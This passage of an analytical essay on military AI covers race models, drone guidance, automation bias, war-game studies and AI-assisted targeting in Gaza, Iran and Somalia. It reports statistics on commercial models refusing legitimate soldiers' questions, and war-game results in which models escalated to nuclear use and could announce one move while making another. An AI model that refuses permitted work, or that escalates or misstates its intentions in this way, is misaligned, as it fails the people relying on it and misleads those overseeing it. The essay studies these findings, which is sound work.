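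Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private knowledge. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Because the researchers chose this case as an illustration, it doesn't test their model, but it does show how a state can give up caution to catch a rival that is actually behind.

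### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn more about a technology as time passes. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

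In one example, one state is ahead and hostility is fairly low. Suppose the most powerful version of the technology has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Both states hold off, and if the state that is behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Under the model's rules, the overall chance of disaster is then about 4 per cent. Now suppose engineers reduce the risk of the powerful version to 16 per cent. Both states decide that the risk is worth taking and deploy it at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent.

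This is a precise form of Schwarz's worry that a limit can do harm by making a weapon easier to use. Stafford and colleagues think this could happen with autonomous weapons, if partial improvements persuade governments to field them while serious risks remain. But if both states would deploy the powerful version anyway, as they might if they were very hostile, making it safer only reduces the danger.

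Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. They find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if hostility is high and the trailing state has a crude version of the technology with a good chance of working. While it is behind, that state can win quickly only by deploying something it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Until then, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster that hurts them both.

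People seem to react to falling behind in much the same way. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The paper concludes that competition shaped these choices, not just attitudes to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of the game in which an unsafe step moves a player 1.5 times as far as a safe one, but the player may lose everything at the end.

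### When it pays to hold back alone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can be worse than a rival's victory, but by no more than victory is worth to the winner. Several newer models drop this restriction. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, considers two sides that each choose whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

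But neither side in that model wants to hold back alone. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so both sides face the same danger whether one builds or both race. The side that holds back gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that competitors may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different result because a state that "pauses" in their model can still win. It takes every precaution and develops more slowly, but causes no catastrophe if it wins. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, based on surveys of experts. Their equations give the minimum ratio of a catastrophe's harm to a safe win's benefit at which a state should pause. The figures below assume that the winner takes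 everything and that luck plays a fairly small part.

| The state's position | It should pause if its rival pauses | It should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance if both do the same | Always | Above 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance if both do the same | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

If both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader should pause and the other state should race. The leader's chance of winning then falls from 88 to 62 per cent, so its caution is a handicap. It pauses because reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning.

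Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The thresholds would be much higher if the risk from racing were much lower than 15 per cent. The figures also don't apply to drones or targeting software, whose failures would rarely be catastrophes on that scale.

### The assumptions that decide the result

All of these models assume that safety reduces speed or performance. In Armstrong and colleagues' scoring, each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. If going fast in the worked example raised a state's chance of winning to only 55 per cent against a careful rival, and added a similar five points against a fast one, caution would be the better choice once the accident loss exceeded five points instead of 20. It is therefore crucial to know whether real limits reduce performance, which can't be learned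 from a model.

A state's caution also depends on whom an accident would harm. When the United States moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, according to a figure that Stafford and colleagues cite. A state that bears such losses itself has a strong reason to be careful. An accidental war would also hurt its rival, and the state may ignore that part of the harm.

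Suppose going fast in the worked example causes an expected loss of 30 from accidents. If the state that goes fast bears the whole loss, it does better by being cautious. If half falls on its rival, each state counts only its own 15 and goes fast. Each then also loses 15 from its rival's accidents, and both end up with a payoff of 20. An agreement would be worth even more in this case, but a self-interested state has less reason to be cautious alone.

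The models disagree about what happens if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then take less care, because their model divides a fixed responsibility for safety between the two states, so each benefits less from its own precautions. The LessWrong essay suggests that a second careless developer would instead add to the danger, in which case holding back could be worthwhile whatever the rival did. This assumption seems to fit weapons better, since two armies with unreliable drones will probably have more accidents than one.

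Most of the models also have a single prize and a single end point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries develops the technology, though the other still gets some benefit from it. The more the loser gets, the less reason there is to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold at which evenly matched states should pause unilaterally falls from 8.9 to 5.9.

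Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits for as long as no disaster happens, and the danger grows as the best system gets further ahead of safety research. They study two patterns, racing and "pacing". In pacing, the leading firm stops and waits for safety research to catch up, even while its rival races to close the gap. Only racing is stable at low risk, only pacing is stable at high risk, and either can happen at intermediate risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

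Much of military AI looks more like this than like a race for one prize. Hegseth expects the race to last for the foreseeable future, and suppliers keep releasing new models. A force that spends an extra month on testing usually loses a month's advantage, not the whole contest. If that month were worth 10 points in the worked example instead of 100, caution would be the better choice once the expected accident loss exceeded two points. But the month could be worth far more if a war began during it.

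## What limits on AI systems cost and prevent in use

Whether limiting a military AI system is worthwhile depends largely on how much the limit reduces its performance. Measurements exist for two kinds of limit. Researchers have counted how often commercial models refuse military requests, and Ukrainian units have learned how much performance they lose by steering attack drones by hand under heavy jamming. There is less evidence of what limits prevent, and most of it comes from accidents, experiments on human operators and simulated wars.

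### How often models refuse military requests

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models, whose rates of outright refusal ranged from 26 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 45 per cent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also returned blank responses to 13 per cent of the questions, probably because separate safety software blocked the answers.

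These figures describe the hardest cases, since the veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused. If one in 20 of a headquarters' questions were like these, a model that refused 60 per cent of them would be refusing 3 per cent of all questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for military users and benefits if buyers think general-purpose models are unsuitable.

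In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent. They had screened out violent wording, which probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek R1, which took both tests, refused only 1.3 per cent of these questions. Wrong answers were a bigger problem, ranging from about 5 per cent for the best models to 19 per cent for the worst. They are also harder to notice than refusals, so an officer may act on a wrong answer about whom the law protects.

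A third test suggests that refusals depend more on the form and wording of a request than on how many people could die. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise states in nuclear-policy scenarios. Each model gave a valid answer more than 99 per cent of the time. So GPT-5.2, which refused almost all of the veterans' questions, hardly ever declined to say whether a country should threaten or use nuclear weapons. The tests aren't strictly comparable, though, because picking an option from a list is different from writing out an answer.

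Refusals can also change with a setting unrelated to the user. In the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 per cent of the questions when it answered immediately and 83 per cent when it reasoned first. A unit that switched on reasoning to get better answers could find the model refusing many questions it used to answer.

Anthropic and the government fixed Claude's refusals of public-health prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the fix required users who could report the refusals and a supplier willing to act on them. The Pentagon would also have to wait for a new model and test it, so a refusal during an operation would probably not be fixed before the operation ended.

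None of these tests covered Claude Gov or any other model made for government users, and such models may refuse much less. They also did not measure any benefit from refusing military users' requests. A refusal may stop a criminal from getting help with a bomb, but a soldier who asks the same question often has a lawful reason.

### Human control when the enemy jams the link

The pilot of a small attack drone watches its camera feed and sends commands back, usually by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. The pilot then can't steer, and a basic drone will probably miss or crash. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour needs 12 to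 18 seconds to cross that distance, so the pilot loses control on the final approach, when aim matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Terminal guidance moves this last step onto the drone. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. A computer on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers into it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but if it fails, the drone continues its attack and nobody can call it off.

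CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Without it, even highly skilled pilots reach only 30–50 per cent. Units that used to need eight or nine drones to hit a target can often do so with one or two.

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance systems, not from a controlled trial. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable" distance of the aiming point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Ukraine was only beginning to use the technology in 2024, when it started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones while building nearly two million drones in all.

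Newer data mostly concern single products. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the TFL-1 module, which guides a drone over its final 400 to 500 metres, hit the target in all of its first ten test launches. A module that hits 75 per cent of the time would do this in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that TFL-1 beats the earlier estimate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 could hit vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. According to Trench Art, small attack drones began to carry this kind of guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

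So far, the software has mainly taken over the final approach, while a person still chooses what to hit. Valle wrote in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, 2026). The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, 2026).

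If Ukraine required pilots to steer drones until impact, it would lose most of the gain from terminal guidance. It would lose much less by requiring them only to choose the target, because the software can often lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. The loss is greater if long-range jamming or a hill cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target. The drone must then turn back, fly on blindly or choose a target by itself.

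Human control can also weaken while the rule stays the same. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, that a pilot may not see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square. A pilot who approves a target without seeing it is trusting the software's choice. CSIS describes one guidance kit that can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan doesn't show who is inside.

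Engineers can sometimes keep a person in control without losing performance. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so its pilot can steer it all the way to the target. StrategyPage's *Winning* reports that 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones have such cables, though it doesn't explain the figure. For air defence, Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor that shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 per cent of the process automated and a single click from the operator. The click takes little time, but an operator facing dozens of incoming drones may not be able to give each one much thought.

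### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot software classifies objects partly by how they fly. A battery can fire automatically or only when its crew orders it to. On 23 March 2003, the software misclassified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was heading towards them and fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

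The British inquiry blamed the Tornado's loss on several factors. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad and not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms.

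The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. A rule that made them hold fire a little longer might therefore have saved the aircraft, but it might also have led to the crew's deaths if the target had been a real missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the identification equipment and the weak links between air-defence units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of roughly one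 in 20,000, which would look excellent in most tests. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Requiring a human decision was evidently not enough by itself, since the Tornado's crew died after people decided to fire. Those people had little information beyond the machine's output. Narrower classification criteria and a working link to other radars would probably have protected the Tornado better than requiring another person to approve the order to fire.

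### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. In the NASA study of engine shutdowns, most crews with an automated checklist followed its bad advice even though, unlike the Patriot crew, they had contrary evidence in front of them.

The same study shows that a biased check can still stop some errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers resist bad advice a quarter of the time, as those crews did. They would stop about 12 of the wrong strikes and let 38 through. If they resisted three-quarters of the time, like the crews with a paper checklist, they would stop about 37. Real targeting staff may do better or worse than pilots in a simulator, but the example suggests that how software presents its advice can matter as much as whether a person approves it.

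In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task and offered them advice. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make overreliance worse. But the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and the experiment did not reproduce the pressure of combat.

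Supporters and opponents of human approval can both use these results. They support Hill and Gerras's complaint that approval may slow a force without making it safe. They also suggest simple ways to improve approval, such as showing reviewers the raw image before the software's verdict, or adding known errors to the list to test whether reviewers notice them. Without either measure, a force has little idea which errors its reviewers catch.

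### Language models in war games

Two of the disputed limits, trained restraint and the rule that people decide on the use of force, are also relevant to how language models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose their actions simultaneously. They could announce one action and take another. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

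Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Claude crossed that threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures may overstate actual use, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above a tactical strike, so a side that only made the threat could count as having used tactical weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated lower-level choices by GPT-5.2. No model made even a minimal concession.

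The games also offer a small test of whether restraint is a handicap. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted on it. Its opponents came to exploit this, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful answers made it cautious. But when GPT-5.2 played an open-ended game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This fits the argument that restraint is less of a disadvantage when both sides accept it, though it was a single game.

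The restraint was also unreliable. When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won six of eight against the other models. A buyer who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

Victory in these games means more territory or the other side's collapse, and the score doesn't count the dead, so it is doubtful that the losing strategy was the worse one. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly that games between models show how models behave but provide little evidence about crises that people control. The escalation doesn't surprise them, because models learn from strategic writing that contains much more about threats than about backing down or accepting defeat.

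Whether a model escalates may depend as much on the rules of the war game as on the model's training. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a war game between two nuclear states in which models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They played each version only a few times and say that they can't separate the possible causes. If they are right that goals affect escalation, a staff officer could make a model more aggressive just by asking it how to win.

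The most systematic data come from Jensen and colleagues, who tested models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

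This looks far calmer than Payne's result, but part of the gap arises because Payne counted games instead of decisions, and a low risk per decision can add up to a high risk over a long crisis. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives the two sides 31 or 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once.

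The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once couldn't tell whether the model would give the same answer again. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of answers choosing a nuclear option rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Most of the other models barely changed. The researchers collected no human answers, so their results don't show whether experts would choose differently.

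An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, included 107 national security experts. According to Payne's summary, models were significantly more aggressive than people in a crisis between the United States and China. A newer simulation, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), offers some evidence that instructions can help. All eight models escalated more when the researchers primed them with coercion, but references to norms strongly reduced escalation.

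These studies show why one might require a person to decide on the use of force. They can't show how many disasters such a rule would prevent, because none measured whether a commander would have rejected the model's advice. That is the experiment most worth running, because automation bias may lead commanders to accept advice they should reject.

### Which limits cost most

Continuous human control is the most burdensome limit in this evidence, at least for radio-controlled drones near a jammer. If the hit rate falls from 75 to 15 per cent, a unit needs five times as many drones for the same number of hits. Directive 3000.09, the American rule, does not require such control, so Ukraine's experience is a weak argument against it.

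Trained refusals cause problems in a narrower area. They can make a commercial model nearly useless for questions about weapons or terrorism while hardly affecting other work, and there is little sign that they prevent the military harms people worry about most. A government version with fewer refusals seems better than asking soldiers to guess what a civilian product will answer.

Requiring a person to choose the target has been a fairly small military disadvantage in Ukraine. The disadvantage will grow if jamming reaches further or drones arrive in larger numbers. The benefit varies even more, since a pilot who studies a clear picture can stop a mistake that a tired officer with a list of 100 names would miss.

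A ban on using language models to control lethal weapons probably limits military capability very little at present. The drones that raised Ukraine's hit rate use small image-recognition models, so Anthropic's ban would not have applied to them. One module, with its camera and computer board, costs $50 to $100. Newsday reported that the engineer Missy Cummings wants government agencies to prohibit generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon because it makes too many mistakes. The unstable answers about nuclear weapons support her view, though they come from models that developers have since replaced. The ban would limit military capability more if language models became good at directing large groups of drones, which is close to what Hegseth hopes his battle-management agents will do.

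Limits that engineers set before fighting starts tend to bring the most benefit relative to their drawbacks. Narrower criteria for classifying an object as a missile, tests that include friendly aircraft, and a second source of identification all take time and money in peacetime, but they add little or no delay when a crew has a minute to decide.

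## Whether looser targeting rules bring military gains

An army loosens its targeting rules when it accepts less certainty about a target, accepts more civilian deaths per strike or gives officers less time to check targets. Any of these changes allows more strikes. AI mainly adds pressure to shorten the checks. More strikes help an army only if they weaken the enemy more than the extra mistakes strengthen it. The strikes that a proper check would have stopped are probably among the least useful, so doubling the number of strikes is unlikely to double the gain.

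### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many characteristics associated with militants they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names.

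The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. But early in the war, the army did not require anyone to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or to look at the underlying intelligence, according to an extract from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024). One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

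The Israeli army did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, but Israel disputes how much the machine decided. The army says the output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Both accounts could be true, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 names included about 3,700 people Lavender had misidentified. Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these errors, because a wrongly marked man would pass.

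The army saved surprisingly little time in return. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At five minutes each, they take about 3,100 hours, but 20 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish them in under three weeks. An officer would still have to confirm shortly before each strike that the person was there, and some targets might get away during a longer check. But officers could review the evidence that someone belonged to Hamas days before the strike, without delaying it.

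What the army gained is harder to determine, because the officers described how many people it could target, not how much the strikes weakened Hamas. The military did later lose some of a supplier's technology during the war because of how it treated civilians. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled certain cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used the company's servers to store Palestinians' phone calls. That dispute was about mass surveillance, not Lavender, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

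### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System to choose targets. The software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested munitions. Claude, which had been part of the system since late 2024, helped officers sort possible targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

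American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, according to the White House. These included 1,500 air-defence targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets.

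It is unclear how many of these targets AI chose. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the armed forces mostly use AI to find unknown or moving targets, while analysts have spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites. The accounts could both be true if Claude mainly ranked sites already on those lists, though neither establishes this.

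The campaign's early results support the case for speed. A radar destroyed in the morning can't help shoot down aircraft that afternoon, and a leader may move before a slow headquarters finishes its review. But speed did not bring victory. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, reportedly told Washington that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked crossing the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections.

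Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The evidence fits his view, but nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. Iran might have shot down more aircraft or fired more missiles.

After the opening days, though, a shortage of targets to approve was evidently not what kept the United States from winning. Cooper's forces nearly ran out of listed targets in under five months. If more careful review had slowed them by a tenth throughout, they would have reached that point about two weeks later. A force could reasonably use faster procedures for air defences and moving missile launchers in the first hours of a war, then take longer over fixed buildings, which analysts can also check before the war starts.

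### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the Minab County prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus, replacing the total of 168 that Iranian state media had given earlier. Some reports gave higher figures, such as the 168 children and 14 adults that CNN attributed to state media.

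In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry appeared to show that the US military had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. The school stood in the same walled compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The building had once been part of the base but was converted into a school more than a decade before the strike. One American analyst had identified it as a school as early as 2019, but the people who developed targets did not know this, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blames a missed note and computer systems that did not communicate with each other.

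CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. This is the most direct evidence from Iran of what a force can lose by skipping a check.

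The check would probably have required little work. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A ten-minute search on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 staff hours, and analysts could have done much of that work before the war.

No published account establishes that AI chose the school. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but also says that the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources say instead that the compound probably came from the list of fixed sites that human analysts had built over decades. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but Futurism, citing the same newspaper, reported that investigators were looking into whether AI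 had contributed. O'Connor mentions later media reports of an over-reliance on AI.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it could have contributed to the deaths by speeding up the decision and leaving fewer chances to verify that intelligence. This danger is plausible in the campaign as a whole, but applying it to Minab assumes that the target passed through the AI system and that this shortened the review. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that used Claude.

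American forces made similar mistakes before they used Claude. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. AI might even have prevented the Minab strike if the Pentagon had used it to compare old and new images of every fixed site. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

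Hegseth had also cut the size of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked on preventing these errors. The cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the problem predated the cuts.

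The strike on the school also helped the Iranian government. Iran's negotiators named their team "Minab 168", and the country's footballers wore pins with the number when they arrived at the World Cup. It is hard to say how much this affected the war, but the United States gained no military benefit from hitting the classrooms.

As far as outsiders can tell, the Pentagon has been slow to learn from the mistake. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a fuller review of the intelligence. A separate team of investigators submitted its findings to US Central Command in April. CNN's sources said the command then restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers still bombing Iran avoid similar errors. A US official replied that the investigation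 was meant to replace the third stage, and blamed the delay on failures going back years.

Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list and when the Pentagon would publish its report. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. It had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month.

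### Maven's first years in Somalia

A single disaster can't show whether AI and looser rules make mistakes more common, but there is a longer record from Somalia. American forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures from a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars.

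| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly to civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. This pattern fits Schwarz's worry that usable weapons lead to more violence. The software did not offset the increase by making each strike safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars, likewise reports no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

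But Maven may not have caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. The looser rule alone could explain both the extra strikes and the probable rise in civilian deaths per strike. The figures also do not measure whether the extra strikes weakened al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group.

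### Bombing and shelling in earlier wars

Researchers have studied the military effects of killing civilians more thoroughly in older wars. The main difficulty in measuring these effects is that armies usually bomb places where the enemy is already strong. A bombed village may see more fighting afterwards because it was already dangerous. A useful study therefore has to compare places that were alike before the bombing.

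*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, by the economists Dell and Querubin, uses an early targeting algorithm to study the effects of bombing in South Vietnam. American planners calculated a security score for each hamlet and rounded it to a whole number. A score of 2.49, for example, became a 2, while 2.51 became a 3, even though the two hamlets were almost equally secure. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were much more likely to be hit by air strikes than those just above it. Because the two groups were otherwise similar, later differences between them were probably due to the bombing.

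The bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and made people less active in non-communist civic groups. Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions where American forces followed different strategies. The strategy that relied on overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States. This finding is consistent with the bombing result but less certain, because the regions could have differed in other ways.

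Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reached a similar conclusion about Vietnam in 2011, finding that bombing shifted control of hamlets towards the insurgents. They tracked who controlled individual hamlets over time and used several statistical methods, including matching bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed.

The political scientist Jason Lyall (2009) found the opposite effect in Chechnya. Russian artillery there used "harassment and interdiction", which Siroky and Dzutsati describe as firing on random days and at random intervals, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall matched villages that the Russians shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that they did not shell. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others.

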